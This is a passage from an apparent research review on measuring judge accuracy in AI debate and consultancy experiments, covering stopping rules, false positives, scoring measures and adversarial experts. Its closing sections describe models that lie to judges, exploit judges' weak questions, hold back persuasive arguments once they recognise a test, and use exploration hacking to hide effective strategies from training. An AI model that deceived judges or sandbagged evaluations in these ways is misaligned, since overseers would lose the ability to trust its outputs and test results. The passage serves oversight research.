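| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 4.2 | 0.01 bits |

Debates between people were the only setting in which the average round improved the judge's score by more than the per-round penalty. In the other three settings, judges continued for longer and gained almost nothing by this measure, partly because the log score deducts so much for confident mistakes. A judge who always finishes at 95% and is right 80% of the time gains 0.93 bits on each success and loses 3.32 on each failure, for an average of only 0.08 bits per session, or 0.02 bits per round over four rounds.

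Debates between people saved judges less reading than their fewer rounds would suggest, because debaters used more of their allowance. Together, the debaters wrote about 1,319 characters per round, while consultants wrote 1,004. Multiplying by the average number of rounds gives roughly 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so a debate was about 89% as long. An experimenter who matches rounds may therefore give judges different amounts of text.

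Some judges stopped too early despite the scoring. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and stopped at once, before anyone could challenge the new reasoning. With 154 debates and an accuracy of 84%, these percentages represent about six and two debates, respectively.

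Six debates are too few to show that early stopping causes mistakes. The comparison also needs the share of correct verdicts that came after one round, which Michael and colleagues don't give. If a quarter of correct verdicts also came after one round, short debates would be no more likely to end in error than long ones. Judges probably settle easy questions sooner, which further complicates the comparison. To measure the effect directly, an experimenter could randomly choose some of the judges who want to stop after one round, make them continue, and compare their accuracy with that of the judges allowed to stop.

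Michael and colleagues suspect that the scoring didn't account for the time and effort of judging another round. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so finishing early didn't raise anyone's pay, but judges may still have wanted to move on. They suggest requiring another round after the first and after any change of side, or rewarding correct verdicts more heavily. A fixed number of rounds prevents judges from stopping early, but a judge can still change sides in the last round.

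The debaters are no better placed to decide when to stop. In pilot sessions, Michael and colleagues had them continue until both agreed to stop. Debaters who were right often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story. Others kept returning to the same point because they couldn't tell whether their answer had satisfied the judge.

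### A last round that nobody can answer

When an expert knows that a round is the last, it can make a false claim without risking a reply. In the invented debate about the pilot Ines, the expert arguing for the faulty gauge could end by claiming that the engineer had reported the fault before the ship turned back. Nothing in the story supports this, but the opponent has no turn left to say so. Both experts can do this if they write the last round simultaneously, but only the second speaker can if they take turns.

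Michael and colleagues think a fixed length weakens debates. In their own sessions, another round was always possible, so a debater who lied had to expect a challenge. They suggest that this pressure may have made the arguments more informative than those in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, where nobody had to defend a rebuttal.

A simple model shows how much uncertainty is needed to discourage a lie. Let *q* be the probability of another round, and assume that the opponent will expose the lie if there is one. If an unchallenged lie raises the expert's chance of winning by 10 points and an exposed lie lowers it by 30, the expected change is

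10(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 10 − 40*q*.

The lie is worthwhile only if *q* is below 25%. In a known last round *q* is zero, so lying is always worthwhile. An experimenter could instead continue after each round with a probability of two-thirds, which gives an average of three rounds and means this lie is never worthwhile. The number of rounds would then vary, but drawing one number per question and using it for both debate and consultancy would keep the comparison fair.

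Even when the judge decides when to end the session, debaters may have some idea of when that will be. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters could see the judge's current probabilities, so a debater facing a judge already at 95% could guess that the next speech might be the last.

So far, there is little evidence that prompted models take advantage of the final turn. Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second speaker could answer the opponent's last argument and the opponent could not reply. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy. But the model of incentives above describes experts who have learned what wins, and the debaters in this study had no training in debate. Reinforcement learning could teach a debater to save its boldest claims for the end, so the null result may not hold for debaters trained on the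 judge's verdicts.

Judges can partly protect themselves by ignoring any new claim in the last round that lacks a verified quotation. They would still have to decide whether a false answer to an earlier point counts as a new claim, which will often be hard because the last round is for answering earlier points.

### Problems that need more rounds

Debate theory predicts that extra rounds will help with some problems and not others. Irving and colleagues argued this in 2018 using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In their model, the judge can do any polynomial-time computation, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The experts have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

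Without experts, the judge can solve only the problems in the class P. If one expert may make one statement, the judge can also solve problems in NP, for which a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check even when the puzzle is hard to solve. If an opponent may then reply, the judge can solve problems of the form "there is a plan that works against every possible response". One expert states the plan, the other states the most damaging response it can find, and the judge checks whether the plan works against that response.

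Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the problems the judge can decide. The resulting classes form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow with the size of the problem, debate lets the judge decide the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Deciding who wins certain board games with perfect play is one such problem, because the answer depends on a long sequence of moves and replies. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that each level of the hierarchy contains problems that the level below does not.

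On this account, a second round adds nothing when one checkable statement can settle the problem, which may be true of many questions in the experiments above. A program is wrong if it fails on a single permitted input, so a critic only needs to name such an input, provided that the judge can work out what the program should have done. In the QuALITY debates run by Michael and colleagues, a few short passages were often enough to settle the question. Although rebuttals did not help on such tasks, they could still help a great deal on problems that depend on a chain of moves and replies.

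The theory doesn't predict the results of real experiments very closely because it assumes that experts anticipate the best objection and judges check without mistakes. In practice, experts overlook evidence and judges misread it. An extra round could help on a shallow problem by letting an expert produce a quotation it forgot earlier, or it could do harm by distracting the judge. To test the prediction, an experimenter could write problems that differ mainly in how many alternating steps they require and see whether the best number of rounds increases with that depth.

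### Stopping when the verdicts settle

Problems of different depth may need debates of different length, and a program could choose the length for each problem. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu et al., 2025) proposes such a rule for groups of models that judge an item together by discussing their verdicts over several rounds. After each round, the method estimates how agreement is distributed across the group, and it ends the discussion when this distribution is nearly the same as in the previous round.

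The rule was designed for collaborative discussion, in which every model tries to find the right verdict and may revise its own. In judged debate, the experts keep their assigned sides, so their agreement can't be used to decide when to stop. An experimenter would have to use the judge instead, for example by sampling several verdicts after each round and stopping when the proportion for each answer no longer changes.

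A stable verdict can still be wrong. A judge who believes a false claim in the first round may be just as sure after the second, and the rule would end the debate before the opponent found the passage that refutes it. An expert who could influence when the rounds end would also have a new way to win, by convincing the judge early and then giving it no reason to reconsider. A minimum of two or three rounds would reduce both risks, but it would also reduce the savings that adaptive stopping is meant to provide.

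Experimenters can test such a rule without running debates under it. They can generate six-round sessions, collect a verdict after each round, and calculate where the rule would have stopped and how accurate the judge was at that point. This shows how the rule works with experts who expect six rounds, but experts who know the session could end sooner might put their best evidence first.

### Choosing and testing a limit

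Researchers who fix the number of rounds should report judge accuracy after each round. This is easy with model judges, because separate calls can judge the transcript cut off after one round, after two, and so on. Using separate calls also prevents an early verdict from influencing a later one. With human judges, either different people should judge the different lengths, or the same people should report a probability after every round, though they may then stick to their first impression.

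The report should also count the verdicts that changed in each direction. Suppose a judge gets 300 of 400 questions right after one round and 304 after three. Accuracy has risen only from 75% to 76%, but the judge may have corrected 24 wrong verdicts and abandoned 20 right ones. The later rounds would then have influenced the judge considerably, and the experimenter should read the 20 debates in which they did harm.

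A cut-off transcript is not quite the same as a short debate, because experts who expect three rounds may hold back material they would use if they had only one. Testing the effect of length therefore requires some debates that actually have fewer rounds, with experts who know this and the same total number of words. A 900-word debate gives each expert 450 words in one round, 225 in each of two, 150 in each of three, or 75 in each of six. The total allowance for quotations should also stay constant, so that debates with more rounds don't reveal more of the source.

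Michael and colleagues found in pilot sessions that tight limits on speech length sometimes made it hard to write a coherent argument. Seventy-five words may be too few to quote a passage and explain it. If six rounds do worse than three within the same 900 words, the experimenter should also try six rounds with 150 words per speech. If accuracy recovers, the short speeches were probably the problem, not the number of rounds.

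To test whether a known ending matters, the experimenter can run two versions of the last round from the same transcript, telling the experts in one that no further round will follow and in the other that there may be another. To make the second statement true, the experimenter continues some of those debates. Judges then see all the transcripts cut off at the same point. If experts make more unsupported claims when they know the round is the last, or if judges are less accurate on those transcripts, the known ending is affecting the result and a random ending would be safer.

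Experimenters should choose the number of rounds using questions separate from the test questions. If they try one to six rounds on the test questions and report the best result, they are picking the highest of six noisy scores, which will tend to be too high. Khan and colleagues avoided this by keeping three rounds for reasons unrelated to the score, even though their model judges did best with one or two.

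## Finding the errors that average accuracy hides

A judge assessing a single expert can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or by rejecting a right one (a false negative). Average accuracy combines the two errors. To separate them, an experimenter computes one accuracy for the sessions in which the expert defended the right answer and another for those in which it defended the wrong one.

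In the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 74% of the time with human consultants and 80% with GPT-4. Splitting the sessions shows a much larger difference.

| Consultant | Accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer | Accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

The 88% estimate assumes that people defended right and wrong answers equally often. When defending wrong answers, GPT-4 deceived the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges noticed GPT-4's dishonesty because it lied clumsily. A judge who caught a lie, or who got GPT-4 to make a good case for the other answer, had strong evidence that GPT-4 was defending a wrong answer. An honest consultant had no equally clear way to prove its honesty, so the judge was left with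 some doubt.

There were 96 sessions with people and 76 with GPT-4, so each percentage in the table comes from about 40 to 50 sessions. Judges caught GPT-4's lies more often than people's, and the 27-point difference is about three standard errors, too large to put down to chance. Judges were also 13 points more accurate when GPT-4 lied than when it told the truth, but that difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

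Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of wrong verdicts in sessions with human experts, and sometimes found several causes for one verdict. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the wrong debate verdicts the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. More practice might keep debaters from leaving out evidence, and closer attention might keep judges from missing arguments. The percentages are rough because each protocol produced only about 25 wrong verdicts.

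### When the expert chooses the wrong answer

If the expert chooses which answer to defend and is usually right, average accuracy depends mostly on how the judge treats right answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore reported results for their open protocols separately for cases where the expert, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly and cases where it didn't. In open consultancy, judges found the expert about equally convincing in both cases, so they were accurate when it was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, where a second expert argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

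Average accuracy can fall even when the gain on wrong answers is much larger than the loss on right ones. Let π be the share of questions on which the expert chooses correctly. If debate lowers the judge's acceptance of right answers by *a* points and of wrong answers by *b* points, accuracy changes by

(1 − π)*b* − π*a*.

On tasks with a hidden article, π was 88%, so *b* had to be more than seven times *a* for accuracy to rise. If a judge's acceptance rate fell by 5 points for right answers and 30 points for wrong ones, accuracy would fall by 0.8 points. On the questions with images, where π was 71%, the same changes would raise accuracy by about 5 points.

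Judges also caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions an expert gets wrong are harder than average. In assigned consultancy, the expert defends wrong answers on easy questions too, and a judge can spot many of those without much help. Results from assigned consultancy may therefore overstate how often a judge would catch an expert's own mistakes.

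### Which mistakes do more harm in training

When verdicts serve as rewards, a false positive rewards a wrong answer, while a false negative only withholds reward from a right one. Elasky and colleagues therefore consider false positives more harmful, although average accuracy counts both errors equally.

Suppose half of a model's solutions are right. One judge accepts all the right solutions and 40% of the wrong ones. A stricter judge accepts 60% of the right solutions and none of the wrong ones. Both judges are 80% accurate, and under both, right solutions earn 0.6 more reward on average than wrong ones. If the mistakes were random, training would favour right solutions equally under either judge.

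But mistakes often have a cause that a model can learn. If the lenient judge accepts wrong solutions because they end with a neat table of passed tests, the model can earn full reward by writing such tables without solving anything. The model still has to solve the problem to earn a reward if the stricter judge rejects right solutions written in an unfamiliar style, but it has to use a familiar one. This is a problem when the only workable solution looks unfamiliar, and the model would learn nothing from a judge who rejected everything.

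False positives also matter more when problems are hard. If only 50 of 1,000 solutions are right, a judge who accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones will be about 80% accurate but will reward 45 right solutions and 190 wrong ones.

### A critic that is free to agree

Kenton and colleagues suggested testing a form of open debate in which both experts could choose the same answer. In the May 2026 experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic can agree with the proposer's solution. It decides whether to do so before either expert speaks, and the two then speak simultaneously for two rounds.

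The programming test used 976 competition problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, and a solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The logic test used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows examples of coloured grids being transformed, and the solver must infer the rule and produce a new grid with every cell correct. In all five pairings, the expert solved more problems alone than the judge did. The gap ranged from about 9 percentage points in the two larger programming pairings to 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the puzzles.

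Because most of the solutions were right, Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. An F1 score combines precision (how many of the judge's "correct" verdicts are right, for example) with recall (how many of the correct solutions receive that verdict). If *A* is the number of right solutions accepted, *R* the number of wrong solutions rejected, and *E* the total number of mistakes, then

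F1 for "correct" = 2*A*/(2*A* + *E*), and F1 for "incorrect" = 2*R*/(2*R* + *E*).

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The table shows the calculation for Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, using the published error rates scaled to 1,000 programming problems. The proposer solves about 737 of them.

| | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 702 | 703 |
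| Wrong solutions rejected | 103 | 176 |
| False positives | 160 | 87 |
| False negatives | 35 | 34 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Almost all the improvement comes from rejecting wrong solutions. A judge who approved every solution would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.42, because the F1 for "incorrect" would be zero.

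Macro-F1 can also mislead because it depends on how often a judge accepts solutions. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making a judge accept fewer solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, avoids this problem because both random judges would score 50%. For the Qwen pairing above, balanced accuracy rises from about 67% to 81%, so accepting fewer solutions can't explain the improvement.

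### Fewer wrong solutions accepted

In the three pairings where debate improved macro-F1, it reduced false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, measured as a share of all problems. The reduction is larger as a share of wrong solutions, the only ones that could produce a false positive. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Expert and judge | False positives, consultancy → debate | False negatives, consultancy → debate | Share of wrong solutions accepted |
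|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 49% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 70% → 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 38% → 43% |

Even with a critic, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half the wrong solutions. The last two pairings showed no significant change in macro-F1, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of up to about 3 points in the gpt-oss pairing or 5 in the smaller Qwen pairing. The last row is less exact because its consultancy run covered more problems than its debate run.

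Elasky and colleagues also had judges assess each solution without any speeches. On the logic puzzles, letting the proposer defend its solution made both judges more accurate but raised their false positive rates. Claude Opus 4.5's total error rate fell from 37.0% to 30.3%, while its false positive rate rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. The defence helped it recognise correct solutions but made wrong ones more convincing. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the defence was harmless.

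Debate also did not always reduce false positives. Claude Opus 4.5's false positive rate was 18.5% after debate, which was lower than after consultancy but higher than when it saw the solution alone. Compared with seeing the solution alone, debate mainly helped it accept more correct solutions. For the larger Qwen pairing and the Gemini pairing, debate led to fewer false positives than either alternative.

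Before drawing conclusions from false positives, an experimenter should read some of them. Elasky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a programming dataset, in which the judge's false-positive rate appeared to be 90% after debate and 30% when it saw only the proposed solution. They traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One problem asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both experts wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the dataset's 1,140 tasks.

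### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues attribute the successes to critics who assessed solutions better than the judge did, and to judges who checked the critics' objections. Every expert model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the unsuccessful pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough. An experimenter therefore has to compare the critic's skill at checking solutions with the judge's, not with the critic's own skill at producing them.

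Further support comes from a test that reused the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing but replaced the judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for consultancy and stayed at about 0.83 for debate. The critic's benefit shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the stronger judge could find more of the mistakes without it.

Part of debate's original benefit also came from the judge's prompt, which included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example independently. Removing these and related instructions raised the original judge's macro-F1 by 8 points in consultancy but only about 1 point in debate. In some transcripts, judges invented errors in correct programs, apparently in response to such instructions. With the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, debate's lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

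Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. On correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings had checked at least 78% of the time under every protocol. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less when a critic was present. No person verified these labels, so the large drops are more reliable than the exact percentages.

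Two programming problems show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, and a given total of subtree sizes, or report that no such tree existed. The program accepted totals as low as *n*, although the smallest possible is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the supplied examples and a trivial case, found nothing wrong, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived that minimum and tried a tree of three nodes with a total of 3, which the program wrongly treated as possible.

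In the second problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this input, though it misreported the output as 0. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence. The objection was in the transcript, so a protocol that gave the judge more criticism might not have helped.

The two conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone. The judge and expert in each pairing also came from the same model family and may have shared blind spots. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring a critic's advantage over the judge on a small labelled sample before using debate to assign rewards.

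### How much better the truth pays

In the three successful pairings, judges were about as accurate as they would have been if they had simply adopted their critics' verdicts. The critics' own verdicts on the solutions were right 89%, 91% and 78% of the time, and the judges' were right 88%, 92% and 81%. The results show that a judge can benefit from an honest critic, but not how it would fare with a critic that gained from misleading it.

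A judge who believes every expert can score highly, as in OpenTrust, but gives experts no reason to be truthful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring that incentive instead. The agent score difference is the score an expert earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

The experimenter runs the protocol twice on a question, once with the expert arguing for the true answer and once with the expert arguing for the false one. *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first session, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer in the second. Because the sessions are separate, the two probabilities need not add up to 1.

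In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example, a judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The agent score difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. When the expert lies, the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.4, so the judge's average credence in the truth is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The table compares this judge with two others, assuming each responds the same way to every question.

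| Judge | *p*(true) | *p*(false) | Accuracy, assigned consultancy | Accuracy if the expert chooses correctly 90% of the time | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the expert | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Slightly favours the truth | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.29 |
| Detects lies | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |

The first two judges always select the expert's answer, so their accuracy is identical. But if an expert is rewarded with the judge's probability, telling the truth increases its reward only with the second judge. The agent score difference measures this, while accuracy treats a probability of 0.6 the same as one of 0.99.

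In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the agent score difference is positive exactly when the judge favours the true answer. One copy always argues for the truth and the other for the falsehood, so switching their sides leaves the arguments unchanged, and *p*(false) = 1 − *p*(true). The difference is then the logarithm of the judge's odds on the truth, which is positive when those odds are better than even. Judge accuracy in such a debate is therefore also the share of questions on which arguing for the truth earns a higher score.

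A probability of zero would make the logarithm infinite, so the experiments by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version of the measure based on the Brier score. Their formula simplifies to 2[*p*(true) − *p*(false)], which is 0.4 in their example. In assigned consultancy with an even split, and in simultaneous debate, this is four times the average credence in the truth, minus two. This version would therefore rank the two protocols in the same order as average credence does. The choice of measure matters more when experts pick their own answers, because credence then also depends on how often they pick the truth.

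The four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on the Brier version, compared with 1.24 for direct answering and between 0.28 and 0.37 for the four forms of consultancy. The experiment used only 100 problems and one judge model. The experts lied because their prompts told them which answer to defend, so the score is evidence about future deception only if prompted lies resemble the lies of a model that has learned to deceive.

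An average agent score difference can also hide errors. Suppose the difference is +0.5 on 90 of 100 questions and −1.5 on the other ten. The average is +0.3, but an expert scores higher by lying on those ten, and training could teach it to recognise those questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should examine the worst cases, since a single harmful action by a very capable system could be catastrophic. An experimenter can at least report the share of questions on which lying scores higher, and check what those questions have in common.

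### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Sorting the verdicts does not reveal some errors, because the judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A judge might reject a faulty program because its comments are untidy, and would then approve a tidier program with the same fault. In the smaller Qwen pairing studied by Elasky and colleagues, the model that reviewed the transcripts classified 30% to 75% of the judge's correct rejections, depending on the protocol, as lucky, meaning that the judge had not done the work to justify them.

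Right answers can also rest on poor reasoning. In one pilot debate by Elasky and colleagues about a mathematical inequality, the proposer claimed that a certain ratio was largest for a sequence that falls by equal steps. The rest of the solution depended on this claim, but the critic accepted it without proof and checked the arithmetic. The final number was right, so an automatic check would have counted the critic's approval as correct. On another problem, accepting a key claim without proof could lead a critic to approve a wrong answer. This was one reason Elasky and colleagues left such mathematics problems out of the main experiments.

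To detect unsupported verdicts, an experimenter needs to know whether a solution contains an error and where it is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this purpose. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth combines law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts identified specific errors in many of the flawed solutions, and in the mixed set they assessed every sentence. A model gets one score for judging whether a solution is flawed and another for finding the same error as the expert. In the science and mathematics sets, it has to find the first error.

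Part of the programming set tests whether a model notices a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. Each item contains a program and an argument with the correct verdict on whether the program works but a mistaken explanation of what is wrong with it. A model that checks only the verdict will miss the error.

Recchia and colleagues used the datasets to test models working alone, but an experimenter could also use them to test debate. If accuracy fell on harder problems, the annotations would help show why. The experts might still be pointing to real errors that the judge couldn't follow, or they might be winning with false objections. The second would be worse for training because it would reward false objections.

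The experimenter would ask the judge to give a verdict and name the decisive error. Suppose a judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but names the annotated error in only 50. The experimenter would need to check the other 30 rejections, because some may be lucky guesses, while in others the judge may have found a real error that the annotator missed or that comes later in the solution. Recchia and colleagues use a model to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error, and the model can also be wrong.

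A judge's stated reason may also differ from the real one, particularly if the judge is a model that writes its explanation after choosing a verdict. An experimenter can test this by correcting only the annotated error and asking for a new verdict. A judge who rejected the solution because of that error should now accept it.

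## Why accuracy on a fixed dataset may not hold against adversarial experts

Judge accuracy measures how often a judge was right against particular experts on particular questions. An adversarial expert, one that tries to get wrong answers accepted, would look for the questions and arguments on which the judge fails.

### An average is not a worst case

Suppose a judge reads debates on 1,000 questions and picks the wrong answer on 50. Judge accuracy is 95%, and the expert with the wrong answer wins 5% of the time. Now suppose one expert chooses which answer to defend and the other opposes it. If the first expert can recognise the 50 questions, it can defend the wrong answer on those and the right answer on the other 950. Accuracy is still 95% because the judge's verdicts are the same, but the first expert now wins every time it defends a wrong answer.

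The expert doesn't have to recognise the weak questions perfectly. If it lies on 60 questions and 40 of them are among the judge's 50 weak questions, two-thirds of its lies succeed, and accuracy is still 95%.

The expert can recognise the 50 questions only if they have something in common. If they all rely on the same statistical trick, for example, the expert may also be able to make more questions like them come up. If such questions rose from 5% to 30% of those the judge sees, accuracy would fall to 70%, even though the judge was no worse than before.

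A small dataset may not contain any of the questions that expose a weakness. If a weakness affects 1% of questions, a sample of 128, the number Kenton and colleagues drew from each dataset, has about a 28% chance of including none of them. Even a judge that answers 400 out of 400 questions correctly could plausibly have a true error rate of 0.75%, or 7,500 mistakes in a million questions.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers a stricter standard that limits the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. A person reviews one claim and counts only their own checks as evidence. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. For example, a conference organiser could compare one of a schedule's requirements with the records, picking it at random so that the model cannot influence the choice.

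Suppose every false claim of a certain kind violates at least a fifth of the requirements. Fourteen independent random checks, all carried out correctly, would miss such a claim at most 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4% of the time, even if the model chose it because it looked convincing. More checks also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected. If the organiser wrongly finds a violation in 1% of checks on true claims, they will reject about 13% of those claims over 14 checks.

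This kind of guarantee requires being able to calculate how often a check would expose a falsehood. If only one requirement in 100 is violated, the same 14 checks will miss the violation 87% of the time. For a question about a character's motives, there may be no way to calculate the chance of exposing a falsehood.

### When checking facts makes the judge worse

Checks without a known chance of exposing a falsehood can even help the dishonest side, as they did in a small 2026 experiment. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and prepared 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. The judge could not read the descriptions but could ask another copy of the model whether they supported a statement from the debate. This fact-checker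 answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest expert won.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not run |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. A single check increased the larger judge's mistakes from 6 to 28, which is unlikely to be due to chance even though the debates covered only 106 questions. The evidence that checking harmed the smaller judge is weaker.

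The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without fact checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest expert. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but nothing about a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". A better fact-checker might prevent such mistakes.

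In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest expert and then trusted the rest of that expert's argument. An adversarial expert could exploit this by filling its speeches with irrelevant facts that are easy to confirm. The debaters in this experiment could not adapt to the checks, because judges with different allowances for checks received the same finished transcripts. Experts who learned what judges tend to check might mislead them more.

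### Weak arguments for the wrong answer

High judge accuracy may also mean that the dishonest side argued badly or conceded, as the models tested by Khan and colleagues often did. Rewording a small part of the prompt made the consultant concede on another 3% of questions. Concessions were rarer on QuALITY, where a long story usually contains some passage that seems to support the wrong answer. On datasets such as MMLU, the expert often had to construct a faulty proof and might then point out the fault itself. Khan and colleagues could not solve this by changing the prompts.

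A short calculation shows how much concessions can inflate the score. Let *c* be the share of debates in which the dishonest side concedes, and let *a* be the judge's accuracy in the others. If the judge always notices a concession, measured accuracy is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If measured accuracy is 88% and a fifth of debates end in a concession that leads the judge to the right answer, the judge was right in 85% of the contested debates. If half end that way, the figure is 76%. Experimenters should also report accuracy on contested debates, although that figure may be too pessimistic. Models may concede most readily when the wrong answer is hardest to defend, and a determined liar would probably lose many of those debates too.

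Khan and colleagues advise against telling the expert to deceive the judge, because a model that knows its answer is wrong is more likely to concede. They recommend giving both experts the same instructions, since in real use nobody would know which one to tell to deceive. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments with models tuned for helpfulness but not honesty, and say it is uncertain whether people could follow arguments from a far more capable system.

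Human experts have no honesty training to limit them, but they may not be the strongest opponents either. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest strategy that could defeat debate may exist, and that their debaters may have missed it or given up too easily. Reading the transcripts would not settle this, because a researcher would have to invent the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would fall for it and whether the honest debater would find a reply. Some researchers propose that a separate team should optimise the expert against the protocol, so that the search for failures doesn't depend on the protocol's designers.

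The judges had also adapted to those particular debaters. Michael and colleagues did not tell them to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually ruled against anyone caught in an obvious lie. This habit works well against clumsy liars but not against an expert who misleads only through selective quotation, and it can hurt an honest debater who misreads the story. An adversarial expert who knew about the habit could avoid statements the opponent could disprove and wait for the honest side to make a mistake.

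Weak arguments for the right answer lower judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict in their human trials and found that in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the expert arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

### Experts who recognise a test

Some models may be able to argue well for a wrong answer but hold back during a test. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. A model's good behaviour in a test may therefore be partly a result of recognising the test.

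The finding concerned models working on tasks alone, so it does not show that debaters hold back. But a model could easily recognise a debate experiment, because the prompt explains the game, the question has two prepared answers, and the story may come from a well-known dataset. The model could then get developers to trust the protocol by defending wrong answers weakly during the experiment, and defend them persuasively afterwards. Its transcripts from the experiment would look like those of a model that is bad at arguing.

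A similar problem can arise in training when a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this exploration hacking in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. For instance, a debater might never use an effective objection, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. They list several other ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to rule the problem out reliably.

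An experimenter could look for the same behaviour without training by disguising some test questions as ordinary requests for a persuasive case. If the model argues much better for wrong answers when the questions are disguised, the undisguised test overstates the judge's accuracy. If there is no difference, the model may be arguing as well as it can, or it may have recognised both as tests.

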